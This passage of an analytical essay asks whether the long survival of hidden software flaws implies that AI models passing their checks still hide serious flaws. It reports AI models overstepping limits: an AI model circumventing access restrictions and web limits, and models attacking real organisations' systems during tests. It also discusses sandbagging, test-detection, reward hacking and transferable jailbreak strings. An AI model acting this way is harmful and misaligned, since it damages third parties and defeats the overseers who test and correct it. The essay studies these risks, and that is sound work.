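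Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) two days after notifying the police. The report also covers cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web access. Anthropic says most of these behaviours came from Claude persistently working around obstacles when it should have stopped. It considers their real-world impact minimal.

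Anthropic has since cut off live web access in its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). That should prevent similar accidents during tests, but it doesn't change the model. The company is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

Anthropic had disclosed more serious incidents on 30 July. Its models had broken into three organisations' systems during security exercises, the earliest in April, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. In the exercises' fictional scenario, the model had to break into another machine and retrieve hidden information. The models instead attacked real systems, using basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear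 evidence that it wasn't.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later search brought the number of cases to four. Someone who read 1,000 of the 481 million transcripts at random would have had about a 1 in 120,000 chance of seeing any of the four. Anthropic needed an automated search to find such rare cases, and it first had to know what to search for.

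### Why nobody has statistics on this

The time from a flaw's appearance to its discovery ranged from about two days for GPT-4o to about four years for glitch tokens, but these cases can't show what is typical. Researchers who measured the lifetimes of software flaws had thousands of CVEs to draw on. No comparable catalogue exists for flaws in AI models, and it would be hard to decide what to count as a separate flaw. For example, the rings that beat KataGo in May 2024 could count as the same flaw that Wang and colleagues found in 2022, unrepaired for at least a year and a half, or as a series of new flaws, each found within months.

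It is also unclear when a flaw in a model begins. When Rumbelow and Watkins published their findings, glitch tokens were about four years old counting from GPT-2's release, but only about two months old counting from ChatGPT's. Land and Bartolo confirmed "SolidGoldMagikarp" as a glitch token in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, although both use GPT-2's tokenizer. A shared vocabulary can therefore cause a new flaw each time someone trains a model with it. The 81 days for the Philadelphia tip are counted from the model's action, but its tendency to submit such forms was presumably older.

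KataGo's developers publish its old versions, so researchers can test when a weakness appeared. The attacker that beat the 2022 version also did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not against a much earlier one. This doesn't prove that the much earlier version lacked the weakness, because the researchers had trained the attacker mainly to beat later versions.

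Outsiders could study KataGo and GPT-J because anyone can download them, but for most leading models they depend on what companies choose to disclose. Anthropic withheld the names of most of the organisations in its October report, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Rumbelow and Watkins could only infer from a change in ChatGPT's answers that OpenAI had fixed it. A company that discovers a mistake in its training data can often correct it in the next model without telling anyone, so a count of public disclosures could miss many of these mistakes.

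Most of these systems are too young to have very old flaws. Developers also replace language models much more often than they rewrite an operating system's network code. If a company withdraws a model after a year, some of its flaws may disappear before anyone finds them.

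## Whether the software record carries over to AI systems

The software record suggests an argument about AI models:

1. Serious flaws stayed hidden for years in code that anyone could read and that experts had reviewed and tested.
2. AI models are harder to read than code.
3. If flaws can survive scrutiny in a readable system, they can survive it at least as easily in a less readable one.
4. So a model that has passed its checks may well contain serious flaws.

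The first premise is true, although the scrutiny was sometimes slight. Perhaps only two people ever studied the heartbeat code in OpenSSL. But people had fuzzed FFmpeg for years, OpenBSD's developers put security first, and both projects still contained old flaws. The third premise is weaker, because reading isn't the only way to find a flaw. A fuzzer can find a memory error in a program that nobody has read, and the program that beat KataGo had no access to KataGo's weights.

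The premises also leave something out. They concern how well flaws hide, but the conclusion also depends on how common flaws are. Let *p* be the chance that a model has a serious flaw before anyone checks it, and *d* the chance that the checks would reveal such a flaw. If the checks never raise false alarms, the chance that a model has a serious flaw after passing them is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

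Suppose the checks catch half of all serious flaws. If the chance of such a flaw before the checks (*p*) is 50 percent, passing them lowers it to 33 percent. If *p* is 99 percent, passing lowers it only to 98 percent, and if *p* is 5 percent, to about 3 percent. For large programs, *p* is near the top of this range, because researchers have found many vulnerabilities in every big project they have measured. For AI models, *p* is close to 100 percent for minor flaws such as glitch tokens, but nobody knows the right figure for flaws that could do great harm, and people disagree widely about it.

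One reason to expect a lower figure for models is that neural networks tolerate small errors much better than programs do. The Linux firewall flaw came from storing one number in too few bits, yet developers routinely store all of a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory, and the model works almost as well. But this tolerance mainly helps with random errors, which tend to cancel out. When training rewards the wrong thing, as it did with GPT-4o's flattery, the errors are all in the same direction, so they don't cancel out.

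### Who makes the comparison

The best-known comparison between AI safety and computer security comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI. His *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) is a fictional dialogue about why secure software is so hard to build. It distinguishes ordinary paranoia, which means blocking the attacks you can imagine, from a security mindset, which also means distrusting the assumptions behind those defences and trying to rely on fewer of them. For example, a programmer with ordinary paranoia might restrict access to the file that contains users' passwords. A programmer with a security mindset would also store only scrambled versions, so that an intruder who reads the file still doesn't have the passwords.

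Yudkowsky wrote in Arbital's *AI safety mindset* that the right mindset for AI safety "has much in common with the mindset for computer security". Intelligent attackers look for any gap in the defences, and a very capable AI system might similarly find a way to meet its goal that its designers didn't foresee. The sequel to the 2017 dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, adds that novelty makes the problem worse. Someone building a simple internet service can look up the usual defences and use components that others have already checked, but the builder of a completely new kind of system has to invent the defences too.

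In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use computer security, space probes and nuclear reactors as precedents for the difficulty of making AI safe. Kraus reviewed the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) and thought its wider case was still unsettled.

People who work in computer security have also made the comparison. In *Security Mindset* (2022), a security professional writing as elspood, who had worked in the field since 2000, recalled teaching programmers that "security doesn't happen by accident". The post applies this principle to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend.

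These writers mostly argue that a system will fail under an intelligent search for loopholes unless somebody designed it to withstand one. They don't rely on measurements of how long old flaws stayed hidden, and few draw conclusions about undiscovered flaws in AI models directly from Heartbleed or xz.

Magill's (2024) talk, *Attacks from Wonderland*, connected Thompson's compiler attack, the xz backdoor and the poisoning of AI models, and recommended better records of where software and models come from. Such records would expose a model that someone had swapped or altered on the way to its users. But they would not have exposed the xz backdoor, because it came from the project's official maintainer. Banerjee applies the information security concept of integrity to AI, where it means keeping systems free of secret or unauthorised changes. Techdirt's *Why Powerful But Hard To Detect Backdoors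 Could Become A Routine Problem* concludes from xz that AI tools will help attackers plant similar backdoors in open-source code.

### Five differences between code and models

The table shows how five differences affect the argument that a model may well contain serious flaws after passing its checks.

| | Code | AI model | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | a person can follow any given line | researchers can explain only parts of the computation | strengthens it somewhat |
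| Agreed test for a flaw | exists for memory errors, often missing for design errors | exists for a few narrow failures | strengthens it |
| Reaction to a search | only what an author programmed | possible if the model recognises tests | strengthens it for hidden objectives, but not for ordinary faults |
| Repair | usually exact, but often slow to reach users | quick to replace if one company runs the model, but hard to correct | mixed |
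| First failure | usually survivable | disputed | raises the stakes, not the probability |

### Readability and open weights

Weights are certainly harder to read than code, but this matters less than it may seem, because people often failed to take advantage of readable code. Anyone could have found the security holes in Viega's Mailman with a text search, but the holes remained for three years. People can also find some flaws by measuring weights instead of reading them, as Land and Bartolo did in their search for glitch tokens.

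The value of public inspection is also central to the dispute over open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, defended them in an open letter. He argued that open models should be safer than closed ones against unintended harm because many people can scrutinise them. He cited the security of open-source software as a precedent.

Zuckerberg's position has since shifted. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). Meta released open-weight models again in August 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). In a new letter, he argued that distributing AI widely guards against concentrated power (Fox Business, *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI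 in everyone's hands*). That argument could hold even if nobody ever found a flaw by inspecting the weights.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, makes a newer and broader version of the inspection argument. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among its signers, including Nvidia, Amazon and the Linux Foundation. The signers argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, while many researchers can examine an open model, find its vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. They say open-source software showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity".

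This is Linus's law applied to AI models, and Viega's objection still applies, because permission to inspect something doesn't mean anyone has inspected it. Weights are also more like a compiled program than source code. The training data and training code are closer to the source. Seger and colleagues (2023) note in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that developers can release each of these separately. Some publish everything, as with the language model GPT-J, but others publish the weights without the training data. In the auditing game run by Marks and colleagues, the successful teams had both the weights and the training data.

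Seger and colleagues wrote before Zuckerberg's 2024 letter, but they address the same analogy. They thought open weights would help little with self-contained bugs such as interface glitches, which developers can fix once somebody reports them. They thought open weights would help more with complex safety problems, because some behaviours appear only after further training and outsiders with the weights can try many versions. But they doubted that access was the main obstacle to understanding how the largest models work, because the methods weren't mature enough to apply to them. This position is more moderate than the claim sometimes credited to them, that weights don't reveal faults the way source code does. Methods for understanding models have since improved, as the auditing games show, so access to the weights is probably more useful to searchers now than in 2023.

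Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further and, according to Fortune (2025), called the debate about open-source AI a "red herring" because he considers language models fundamentally opaque. The Decoder reports that he also said people can see a model's weights without truly understanding what happens inside it, and that the benefit of many people adding to one another's work doesn't carry over "in the same way" from software. Both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Nvidia and Amazon sell the chips and computing services that open models run on.

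Seger and colleagues describe a case that gives some evidence of what public access achieves. Researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and LLaMA-2, to compute strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The strings also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Open weights therefore helped outsiders discover a flaw that closed models shared, but also gave attackers a way to exploit it.

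OpenAI offered $20,000 worth of prizes to people who reported safety failures in ChatGPT. It received more than 1,500 submissions, but few described problems that its own testers hadn't already noticed. The participants could use the model but couldn't examine its weights. More searchers may add little if they all have the same limited access and start with the same obvious ideas.

Seger and colleagues would rather give selected researchers deeper access than release the weights to everyone. For instance, a service could let researchers retrain a model under supervision. This would allow much of the same inspection as an open release. But developers who choose their own inspectors may choose friendly ones, so Seger and colleagues want outside rules for who gets access.

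### What counts as a flaw

AI systems found old software flaws quickly in part because a crash could confirm a guess within seconds. Some flaws in models have equally clear tests, such as whether a Go program loses the game or a language model fails to repeat a word. In such cases, automated search works about as well on models as on code.

Most of the worrying behaviours have no such test. If a model praises a user's business plan, someone has to judge whether the praise was flattery or a fair opinion, and reasonable people may disagree. Users and developers may also want different things. Seger and colleagues give the example of an image generator that can produce nude art, which a developer may consider a problem and some users a feature.

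Software also has old design flaws with no simple test, such as Log4Shell, but its developers at least know many kinds of flaw in advance. A security specialist named Cable thinks that nearly all the vulnerabilities found by leading AI models belong to familiar classes (talk summarised in AI Engineer, 2026). A control that prevents a whole class, such as a programming language that rules out most memory errors, therefore also protects against undiscovered flaws of that class. Model developers can occasionally do something similar. They should get far fewer glitch tokens if they build the vocabulary from the same text they later use for training, but nobody has a comparable way to rule out hidden objectives.

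Software developers can also use mathematical proofs. In the comments under elspood's post, *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible*, one reader expected proving software secure to be considerably easier than many parts of alignment. Elspood agreed that software could have formal guarantees for many, or even all, of the security properties people want. To prove that a model doesn't mislead its users, someone would first have to define that property precisely enough for a proof.

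People who expect AI to shorten the search for hidden flaws in AI systems can point to how quickly it did so for code. Schneier expects a dangerous period at first, because finding and exploiting flaws seems easier than finding and fixing them, but he thinks AI will favour defenders in the end. He also expects the same abilities to work on similar systems, such as the tax code. This is plausible because the tax code consists of written rules, and an accountant can check a supposed loophole by working out the tax. An AI agent looking for a hidden objective in a model has no equally quick way to check its guess. In AuditBench, the agents' guesses could be checked only because the researchers had planted the behaviours themselves. Better agents will probably make better guesses, but someone will still have to confirm them.

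### Whether a flaw can react to the search

An accidental flaw in code stays the same whether or not anyone is looking for it. The xz backdoor, by contrast, stayed inactive when it detected certain debugging tools, but its author had to anticipate each tool and write a check for it. A capable AI model could in principle recognise a test that nobody had told it about and behave well until the test was over.

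Critics of the comparison with computer security object that it assumes the worst by treating the model as an opponent. They argue that a training process has no intentions, so it isn't trying to fool anyone. Treating a model as an opponent is useful only if training has already produced one, which alignment research aims to prevent. Warnings about intelligent attackers may therefore be unhelpful.

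This objection is right about accidental faults such as glitch tokens, but it is weaker for flaws that training selects. Training has no intentions, but it favours whatever earns a high score, which can include unintended tricks that exploit a badly designed reward. If developers also penalise every misbehaviour they detect, a model could learn either to behave well or to misbehave only when they won't notice, and both would earn the same score.

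The evidence on whether models do this is limited. The sandbagging models that fooled the UK AI Security Institute's searchers were trained to do so. While attacking real systems, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, so at least one leading model considers whether a situation is real. A model that mistakes real use for a test might behave well because it thinks it is being tested, but it might also do real damage because it thinks nothing is at stake.

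Testers also have considerable advantages. They can copy a model, put the copy in the same situation thousands of times, and change one word between attempts. Unlike a person interviewed repeatedly, the copy remembers none of the earlier attempts. If a model reveals a hidden flaw in one conversation out of 1,000, the chance that it never does so in 5,000 independent conversations is 0.999^5000, or less than 1 percent.

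Software can be copied and rerun too, and fuzzers do so millions of times without finding every flaw. Copying makes a model easier to investigate than a person, but not obviously easier than a program. Testers of models do have some extra methods, such as retraining a copy to see whether it is holding back, reading its activations, and comparing it with versions saved earlier in training. Repeating tests helps only if the model sometimes shows the flaw during them, so a million clean conversations are no more informative than 5,000 if the model reliably recognises tests and hides the flaw.

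### Whether repairs would come in time

Most reassuringly, the world survived all these software flaws. The largest websites were safe from Heartbleed within days because a patch existed. If developers could repair AI models just as well, long delays in finding their flaws might be tolerable.

Seger and colleagues doubt that they can. They draw on work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who argued that publishing software vulnerabilities usually helps defenders because patches are fairly easy to make, usually remove the problem completely, and often install themselves. Fixes for AI models tend to be imperfect, for several reasons:

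- Developers may not be able to tell which part of a model causes a failure.
- Biases can come from the training data, and removing all of them may be impossible.
- The outputs are partly random, so it is hard to eliminate every bad one.
- A model can't reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from malicious instructions hidden in a document it reads.

The repeated attempts to repair KataGo support this view, since each repair left variants of the same weakness.

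The contrast was clearer in 2023 than it is now, because software patches have turned out to be less dependable. The EDK II fix took months, and maintainers have fixed only a small share of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* warns that defenders can no longer assume they will have time to install a patch after a flaw becomes known. Attackers are getting faster, and their earlier slowness may be part of the reason software survived its old flaws.

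Models that run only on a company's own servers have one advantage over ordinary software. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o for everyone in about 24 hours, while server owners had to wait for each manufacturer to release new firmware. A company can remove the harm by going back to an old version, even if nobody understands the cause. This works only if the old version lacks the flaw, which is likely when the flaw appeared suddenly but not when every version has it.

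Open-weight models lack this advantage, because a developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded. Users may also refuse a repair. A software patch normally protects the person who installs it, but a safety update to a model may remove an ability the user wants. According to Seger and colleagues, anyone could remove the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting one line of code. The signers of the Microsoft letter concede that modified versions of open models are hard to trace or reverse, but they think banning open weights would be the wrong response.

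Amodei published a response to the letter three days later, on 27 July. In it, Anthropic denies ever seeking a ban on open weights and agrees that they increase competition and give customers more control. But Amodei rejects the claims that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Such tests would catch some dangerous models before release, but passing them is only weak evidence that a model has no rare or well-hidden flaws.

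### The cost of the first failure

A vulnerability usually does no harm until an attacker finds it. The firewall flaw was in Linux for twenty years without a confirmed attack, and nobody has found a recorded attack that used Heartbleed before its disclosure. Long delays in finding flaws were often harmless because attackers didn't know about them either. But a model with a harmful hidden objective could act on it whenever the opportunity arose, without needing an attacker.

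In *AGI Ruin*, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky writes that with a sufficiently powerful system, "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". If he is right, the history of successful software patches offers little comfort, because developers would never get to make the patch. Even a small chance of a serious hidden flaw would then be unacceptable, though his argument doesn't make such a flaw more likely in any given model. A 3 percent chance might be fine for a video decoder, but not for a system whose failure could kill everyone.

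The main reply is that dangerous failures are unlikely to come without warning. So far, failures of AI systems in use have mostly been small enough to study and correct, such as GPT-4o's flattery and the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Developers can learn from many such cases before they build anything that could cause a catastrophe, much as Heartbleed led companies to pay for better security. Yudkowsky's answer depends on the words "really dangerous". A weak model may behave well because it couldn't get away with behaving badly, so its good behaviour wouldn't show how a much more powerful model would act.

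The number of different models in use also affects how much damage a flaw can do. The signers of the letter argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Using a wider variety of models would reduce this risk, because a flaw in one might not exist in the others. But openness doesn't guarantee variety. Nearly every Linux system includes the open-source xz Utils, and thousands of products built on one popular open model could likewise share its flaws.

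Recovery also depends on the kind of harm. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. The flaw might be only a gap in the model's safeguards, and the harm would come from a person who found it. Patching the gap would stop the next attacker but not a virus that was already spreading.

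### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides mostly accept that good programmers missed serious flaws for years and that model weights are hard to read. They disagree mainly about what ordinary training produces. If it mostly produces accidental faults, the software record is a reasonable guide, and many of those faults will be annoying but repairable. If it sometimes produces objectives that a model has learned to conceal, the deliberately hidden xz backdoor is a better comparison than Heartbleed, which was an accidental bug, though even xz was simpler than a model concealing its objectives.

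The available evidence doesn't settle this. In the experiment by Marks and colleagues, a model trained to exploit some biases in its scoring went on to exploit others, so a narrow reward can lead to a broader objective. But the researchers had taught the model about those biases and trained it to keep quiet. GPT-4o learned to flatter people without anyone intending it, but it did so openly. Auditing ordinary models with the methods that work on planted objectives would provide stronger evidence, if any suspicions could be confirmed independently.

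People also disagree about whether failures in today's models will give useful warning of failures in later ones. KataGo's weakness is encouraging in one respect, because several other leading Go programs shared it and it persisted in later versions. Anyone who knew about one failure could have predicted the others. The record on cyberattacks is less encouraging. Claude Opus 4.6 could hardly ever turn Firefox flaws into working exploits, but Mythos Preview often could, and tests of the older model alone would have given little indication of this.

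Finally, optimists expect searchers to improve faster than flaws become harder to find. This seems to be happening in code, because old flaws don't become harder to find. With models, the progress that improves auditors may also produce targets that detect audits more reliably. Researchers could measure this by repeating the same auditing game with each new generation of models as both auditor and target. A rising hit rate over several generations would support the optimists, while a falling one would suggest that hidden flaws in models will last longer than those in code.
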